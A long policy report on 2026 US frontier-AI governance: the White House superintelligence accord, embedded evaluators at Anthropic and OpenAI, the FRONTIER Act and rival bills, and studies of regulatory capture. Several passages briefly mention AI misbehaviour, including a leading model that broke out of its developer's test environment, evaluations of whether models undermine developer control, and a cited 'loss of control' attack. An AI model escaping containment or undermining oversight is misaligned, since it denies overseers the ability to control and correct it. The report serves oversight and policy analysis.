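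All this took money and time. When the Associated Press asked what OpenAI stood to gain from its warnings, Liz Bourgeois, a company spokeswoman, mentioned the September pause. The pause is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI only talks, but it is weaker evidence that the company wanted to slow frontier development. A pause when nothing had gone wrong would be stronger evidence, because a chemical company that has just had a leak also shuts its plant, whatever it thinks about regulation.

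None of these acts bound a rival, or the same company the following month. OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, but announced no agreement.

### Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg object

President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

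Sacks had made his case in August in an argument with Amodei on X (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He thought any AI regulator would make models wait in queues like those at the DMV, the state office where Americans get driving licences. He expected this to handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. He also repeated his charge of regulatory capture and wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage by including exemptions based on revenue or training cost.

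The exemption in SB 53 supports Amodei on this point. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but diners are better off with them. He also pointed out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

Sacks's objection about queues applies to a licence but not to embedded evaluators, who do not make anyone wait for approval. His objection about China is more serious for step two, since a limit on how fast American companies develop AI would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei's answer was to keep controls on chip exports while negotiating. That works only if the controls preserve enough of an American lead to allow for caution. Abiri and the supporters of a race disagreed on this same question.

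In a phone call he took on stage at a conference, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier companies train on, so slower frontier development might well reduce its orders. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Huang and Sacks, a venture capitalist, were still advising the president on AI in October. Huang's argument does not address Amodei's reason for coordination, which is that a company that paces itself is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

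Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need a common slowdown, citing Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay supports Huang's claim that companies can hold back on their own. But Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a common slowdown could have kept it behind them.

The president was hearing the case against a slowdown from three men with money at stake. That doesn't make them wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests make Amodei wrong.

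### A one-page accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the signatories. An Associated Press report in December names Altman instead of Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign.

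The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
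- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

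Compared with the promises seven companies made to the White House in 2023, the accord adds an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. Google and Meta had fought SB 1047, which would have required an annual audit, so their signatures matter if they carry out the promise. But the accord's four layers do not limit the speed of development. They don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop or require it to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

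The accord let Trump point to action on safety without asking for a law he opposed. It gave the companies a presidential endorsement of controls they would design themselves, and the task of drafting standards that a later law might copy. This is among the clearest cases of regulatory standing the AI industry has produced. It is not yet capture, which would require the public to lose something, because the alternative was no federal standard on outside audits. It would look more like capture if Congress later adopted a weak standard because the companies had already agreed to one.

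An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The definition could matter much more than the name, because lawmakers might one day use it to decide which models a law covers.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the investigators

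On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to review AI's risks and opportunities and the existing laws that apply to it, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the group is to deal with threats while preventing overregulation.

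Clayton had rejected a pause before he was appointed. He told CNBC that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies could already deal with harm from AI. In an interview about the new force, he said "The risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. Clayton, now the official reviewing the industry, was making an argument that developers had made to the government since at least 2025.

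He also compared AI with aviation, saying the government had promoted flying and safety at the same time. It did so partly by certifying aircraft and pilots, which goes well beyond anything in the accord.

According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is not a conventional regulator. Its members include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo calling Anthropic a national security threat. VietNamNet's *Ông Trump chọn Giám đốc Tình báo quốc gia Mỹ*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also lists Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks. Sacks invests in technology companies and Hegseth's department buys from them. It would be hard to describe this group as captured by Anthropic. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the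 force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

Another member is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Ferguson therefore helps advise the president on how to treat companies that the agency he leads is investigating. This could make the advice better informed, or the investigation more sensitive to the president's wishes.

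Senator Josh Hawley, who had preferred lawsuits to a new agency in 2023, opened his own inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number is an allegation that no court has tested. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, as the Pentagon case showed, and nothing in the accord gives outsiders that power.

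### Who writes the test and picks the tester?

The accord's third layer relies on an independent evaluator, but two former officials doubted that "independent evaluator" meant much yet. One of them, Andrew Strait, who had recently left UK AISI, told the Associated Press that AI, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation, has no universal standards for testing safety and security. Two evaluators could therefore examine the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have done the job properly. A company that can choose between them has some influence over the result.

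Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, objected that the companies were promising to create their own auditing parameters and choose particular evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from CAISI, which was equipped to provide it. He also found it unclear what "embedded" meant and whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

Stosz also has an interest here. He is head of governance at Transluce, which competes for this kind of work, and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting best practices for the field. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published on 13 November, describes the organization's own six-week assignment inside OpenAI.

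He was right about who chooses, but slightly unfair about what the companies wanted from government. Anthropic had asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and a spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, and its representatives said the labs needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. Anthropic also had a recent reason to be wary of a government tester, because the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had forced Fable 5 off the market in June without publishing its analysis.

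Anthropic and Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that an AI company, unlike a bank, can choose its examiners and remove them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The METR and Redwood investigators had already described a similar pressure in their work at OpenAI.

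### What the evaluators got

The companies soon had to decide what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

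Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise *all* of its discussions, a fairly narrow denial. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had meanwhile signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

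The worry about secrets is legitimate, since details of how a company trains its models can be worth billions to a competitor. But the same details often matter for judging whether a model is safe.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval. METR is in the top tier and is so far the only evaluator to reach it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una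 ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack, which might become an evaluator too.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mostly to help OpenAI's researchers. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

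Apollo's task is to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give enough detail to compare its terms with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
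| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo may suggest names |
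| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Public objections | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of an embarrassing failure.

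Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI said the arrangement met its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so a limited pilot satisfies it. Altman's pledge of employee-like access was much stronger. If Mowshowitz is right, the government's voluntary standard gave OpenAI an easier target than the one its chief executive had set in public. The pilot may still lead to fuller access later, as Mowshowitz hoped.

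He was less critical of Anthropic, but wrote in November that neither company's promise of employee-like access had entirely survived "contact with reality". Even so, METR could now publish findings about Anthropic that the company could not veto. Anthropic still chose the evaluator, but giving up control of the findings is some evidence of its sincerity. The strength of that evidence will depend on what happens after METR publishes something really damaging.

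The other two steps had moved less. The United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of step three. The accord's meetings on standards related to step two but set no limit on pace. In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as wanting companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with such a law, and as opposing a federal law that would broadly stop states from going further.

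Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that the risk assessments would constrain what companies do. He wrote that Anthropic had already produced one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions, and that a less careful company could easily do worse.

The accord was still voluntary in December, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The Senate Banking Committee had just questioned Huang about a security matter that could have let advanced Nvidia chips reach China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said his conduct showed why Congress could not leave regulation to the industry's executives. Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Members of both parties were circulating bills but had not agreed on which duties to impose or whether to override the states.

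## Who the 2026 federal bills would bind and which state laws they would displace

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises. The bills that members of Congress circulated in 2026 would make some of those promises legal duties, and some versions would also let the government take a model off the market. In exchange, states would lose some of their power over frontier developers. By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills.

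Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did most of the drafting in the House. In June, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and on 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, pointed out in the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that a leading model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Trahan outlined a revision in November. Meanwhile, Anthropic published a framework for legislation and then wrote a draft bill.

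### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

Congress had already twice refused to pre-empt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against pre-emption in 2025, and supporters later failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

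For three years, the Great American AI Act would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would still have applied. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office also expected the bill to displace a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it could help authors find out whether a company trained AI on their books.

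The federal duties in the draft would also have expired after three years. Large developers would have had a year to publish a safety framework and hire an evaluator, so those two requirements might have applied for only about two years.

Labour groups, civil society and parts of the industry objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that his group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban.

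The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. "New" could mean that existing laws survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. Courts might have to decide whether existing laws survive.

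On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the July version of the bill to "floor" pre-emption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under the July version, a state could not require reports within 24 hours, but under the November version it could. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The November version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

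### What the proposals require

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill and November changes) | Anthropic's framework and draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in annual revenue; most duties only above $500 million | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for firms that pass two size tests | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |
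| Main duties | Safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours; November adds duties on recursive self-improvement | Safety framework, tests for four risks, risk report every six months, incident reports within 15 days |
| Evaluators | Licensed by CAISI; reports every six months | Yearly audit for large firms; licensed evaluators for very large ones, with reports at least every six months | Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department |
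| Power to stop a model | No emergency power; courts can order compliance | Temporary emergency orders from the commerce secretary | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
| Liability | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; evaluators immune from most lawsuits | The same, with up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | Fines that rise with global revenue; compliance gives no immunity |
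| State laws | Laws on model development displaced for three years | New duties on three subjects displaced; November displaces only weaker laws | Some laws on the same three subjects displaced |

In the last column, the size tests, duties and liability come from Anthropic's framework, while the registration of evaluators, the court route and the pre-emption come from its draft bill.

Both House texts define acceptable risk by weighing it against benefits. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator has to judge whether they do, although there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that expectation to justify a larger risk.

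The developer would also hire its own evaluator, but only from organisations that the Commerce Department had licensed as independent of the AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this arrangement draws on the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists while the government sets the licensing criteria. But a licence requirement keeps out lenient evaluators only if the government enforces it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the responsible office in a single line of its definitions.

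Licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and someone who had lost only property could not sue the evaluator. The immunity would not cover the model's developer. Some protection makes sense, because few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, an evaluator's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

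### Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would impose duties only on developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test would cover a laboratory with billions from investors but no product, which is exempt from SB 53's main duties. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its middle tier covers only firms with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and its top tier raises these figures to $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would therefore have only the basic duties.

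Under Anthropic's framework, developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Their public risk reports would need enough detail for readers to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information. An outside evaluator would review each report and could publish criticism, as long as it left out confidential information. In October, Anthropic still reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, so the law it had asked for was stricter than its own practice.

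Anthropic also recognized that companies might shop for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign them to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act does not include random assignment, and this is one of the few places where a developer proposed giving up more control than the House bill would require.

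Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported that the company's main condition for pre-empting state laws was that Congress first pass a "rigorous" federal law. In the framework, Anthropic defined "rigorous" as at least as strong as the strongest measures it had proposed. Even then, it wanted pre-emption to cover only the specific functions that the federal government had taken over.

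### The draft bill and its court route

Anthropic later shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The June framework gave developers 15 days to report incidents, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act allows. If the draft bill kept the 15 days and displaced New York's 72-hour rule, the public would lose a stricter law.

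The Commerce Department could block a model only if a federal judge in Washington agreed, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The judge could agree only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

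This is narrower than the options in Anthropic's June framework, which might also have let the government block a developer's further releases if the developer failed to publish a risk report or denied its evaluator enough time or access. As Baker Botts describes the draft, the government could not block a model over those failures unless the catastrophic risk was also present.

Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order without publishing any analysis, which gave Anthropic a good reason to want a judge involved. Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option, so the Fable dispute can't be the only origin of the idea, but it probably made the option more attractive.

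### How high is a limit of $1 billion or 50 people?

The limits cover potential harm, so the government could act before a disaster. But it would have to convince a judge that harm on this scale was foreseeable, and Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has come close to that scale. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so to block the model responsible, Commerce would have needed a forecast that a similar attack could soon do far more.

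Amodei made that forecast in September when he wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government lawyer could quote him in court, perhaps against Anthropic. The draft would therefore make it riskier for companies to make claims about danger. That would be a good test of their sincerity, but it might also persuade them to say less.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures for its emergency orders, and it counts only harm from a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 criminals carry out separate cyberattacks that each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. The bill also excludes any fall in share prices.

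Neither figure specifies how likely the harm must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 deaths on average, twice the limit. A judge who goes by the average might block the model, while one who asks whether the epidemic will probably happen would not. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, which allows either interpretation.

The two routes also differ in speed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model as soon as the department served the order on its developer. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to rule before a model could be suspended, which would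 protect a company from an arbitrary order but allow more time for a dangerous model to cause harm.

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, which Commerce based on export controls. If Commerce had used the new power instead, it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

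### Three invented developers

Suppose there are three developers. The first is a leading laboratory that earns $30 billion a year, spends $20 billion a year on AI and trains its models with far more than 10^26 operations. The second is a start-up that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 million a year and spends $300 million. The third is an open-model publisher owned by a large advertising company. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and gives away a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

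| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Start-up | Exempt | Model reports and incident reports | Exempt |
| Open-model publisher | Exempt | Exempt | All duties |

The laboratory pays the most under every proposal because it must hire evaluators, give them access to its records and employ people to write the reports. It can also afford this most easily. It earns enough to cover one day of a $1 million daily fine in about 18 minutes, while the start-up needs about 18 days. Fines that rise with revenue, as Anthropic suggests, would narrow this gap and make Anthropic pay more.

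The start-up would have no duties under the Great American AI Act because its revenue is below $50 million. The FRONTIER Act has no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, so the start-up would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. Over three years it has earned $60 million and spent $900 million, which puts it just short of the middle tier. If it spends $500 million next year, its three-year total would reach $1.1 billion, and it would also need a safety framework, a yearly audit and to pay a registration fee. The start-up would remain exempt under Anthropic's framework, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic wants to use regulation to crush start-ups.

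The open-model publisher has a better reason to object to Anthropic's framework. The publisher's model is half the House bills' size threshold but five times Anthropic's, and its research spending meets the financial test. The framework does not single out open models, since a closed developer with the same figures would have the same duties. But only the closed developer could still restrict its model if an evaluator found a problem.

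If the publisher trained a larger model that fell under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally cover modified versions too. The order would bind the publisher, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy. It would therefore work best before release, and a nervous publisher might decide not to release the model at all. That would also hurt start-ups that would have built on it.

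The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so if better training methods made models like the publisher's dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

### OpenAI, the trade groups and election money

OpenAI published a framework about a week before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified pre-emption "far more fully" than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, states could lose their powers before the federal tests existed. OpenAI had changed its position on mandatory duties since March 2025 but had asked for pre-emption throughout.

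The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, also wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would displace only those on three subjects.

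A federal floor would not give CCIA the single standard it wants, because each state could still set stricter rules. CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI law partly because it feared a fragmented system. But at the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it an open question whether CCIA would accept a floor, and what it might offer in return for full pre-emption.

Both sides also put money into the elections to influence who would write the law. Leading the Future, a fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and supports a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards and opposes pre-emption without strong federal rules. Carson, who attacked the Great American AI Act, is one of the group's leaders. These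 figures cover commitments and a single donation, so they do not show how much either side had spent by November.

### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills and had no view on frontier models.

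The majorities are large but not enough to pass a law over the president's objections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump has asked Congress to supersede state rules, and Trahan's floor would do so only in part. Losing Obernolte could therefore mean losing more than one vote, because he might have brought other Republicans with him.

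LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

They will compete with bills that the companies did not ask for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety requirements with independent checks.

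Until Congress acts, the state laws remain in force, and more may follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

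## Studies and arguments on whether the warnings are regulatory capture

The federal proposals before Congress would legally require several practices that frontier companies already follow. A suspicious reader could see this as the result of a long campaign in which companies frightened officials, offered to help, and got rules they could easily live with. Researchers have looked for such influence in interviews, news articles and public comments.

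To show that a danger claim or an asset claim led to regulatory capture, a critic needs four premises:

1. A company made the claim.
2. Officials relied on it.
3. The rule that followed, or the lack of one, harms the public interest.
4. The claim caused that outcome.

Many accusations establish the first premise, and perhaps the second, then point out that the outcome suits the company. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains, Daniel Carpenter, who set out the demanding test for capture with David Moss, argues that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, since a company and the public may want the same rule.

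### Which claims do companies use against regulation?

Companies make danger claims, but they may use other arguments more often to influence regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles about AI regulation. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered the periods around the British, South Korean and French AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article, looking for 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. They also noted any narratives that justified these mechanisms.

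Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Just under half the articles contained a narrative. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. National interest, which included warnings about falling behind in "the AI race", came third, and competitiveness came fourth, in 12. The 11 narratives they describe include something very similar to the asset claim, but none is about catastrophic risk, as the danger claim is.

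That absence is some evidence against the fear-mongering theory, because the first period included the Bletchley summit, which was largely about catastrophe. But the coding may have missed some danger claims. An annotator who thinks of capture mainly as weakening regulation might not count a company's request for a licence. Annotators could also have put an exaggerated warning under a different mechanism on the list, hyping a technology without evidence. And the articles stop a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

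The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the researchers read and what they counted. Nearly a third of the instances came from the 25 articles shared in the forum. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Before discussing their answers, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. They then resolved what disagreements they could and dropped the remaining disputed labels.

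Many of the instances also involve companies breaking or stretching laws on copyright, privacy, competition or labour. Carpenter and Moss would probably not call this capture, because a company that ignores copyright law has not shaped the law in its own favour, even though it may do harm. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

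In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues had heard similar accounts of the industry's arguments in 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other mechanism. One example was the claim that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China.

Some experts also worried that companies' safety frameworks and the 2023 White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. A company that defines the danger in its own framework also partly defines the remedy. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting need not be harmful, since self-regulation can do some good.

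The experts in these interviews described influence from outside the companies, as none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The sample was not random. The interviewer also showed each expert a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some of the answers.

### How officials come to rely on a company's account

A rich company can get officials to rely on it by overwhelming them with technical material that only a rich company can produce. If AI companies did this through public consultations, their comments should cite a lot of research. Tran and colleagues tested this idea on 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information). They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters.

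Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the view that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

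Trade associations cited laws and government documents far more than businesses did. A company can therefore submit a lightly sourced comment while its association makes the legal case. A regulator who reads only the company's comment would underestimate the industry's effort.

Self-citation was also common, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of it, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. About 40 per cent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. This contradicts the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. However, 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

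Counting citations misses the most important evidence about frontier models. Suppose OpenAI had submitted a public comment that included Astra's score on the company's private set of browser flaws. Only OpenAI could have supplied the score, but it would not have raised the citation count because it came from no published source. An official might reasonably give it more weight than fifty footnotes in a university's comment.

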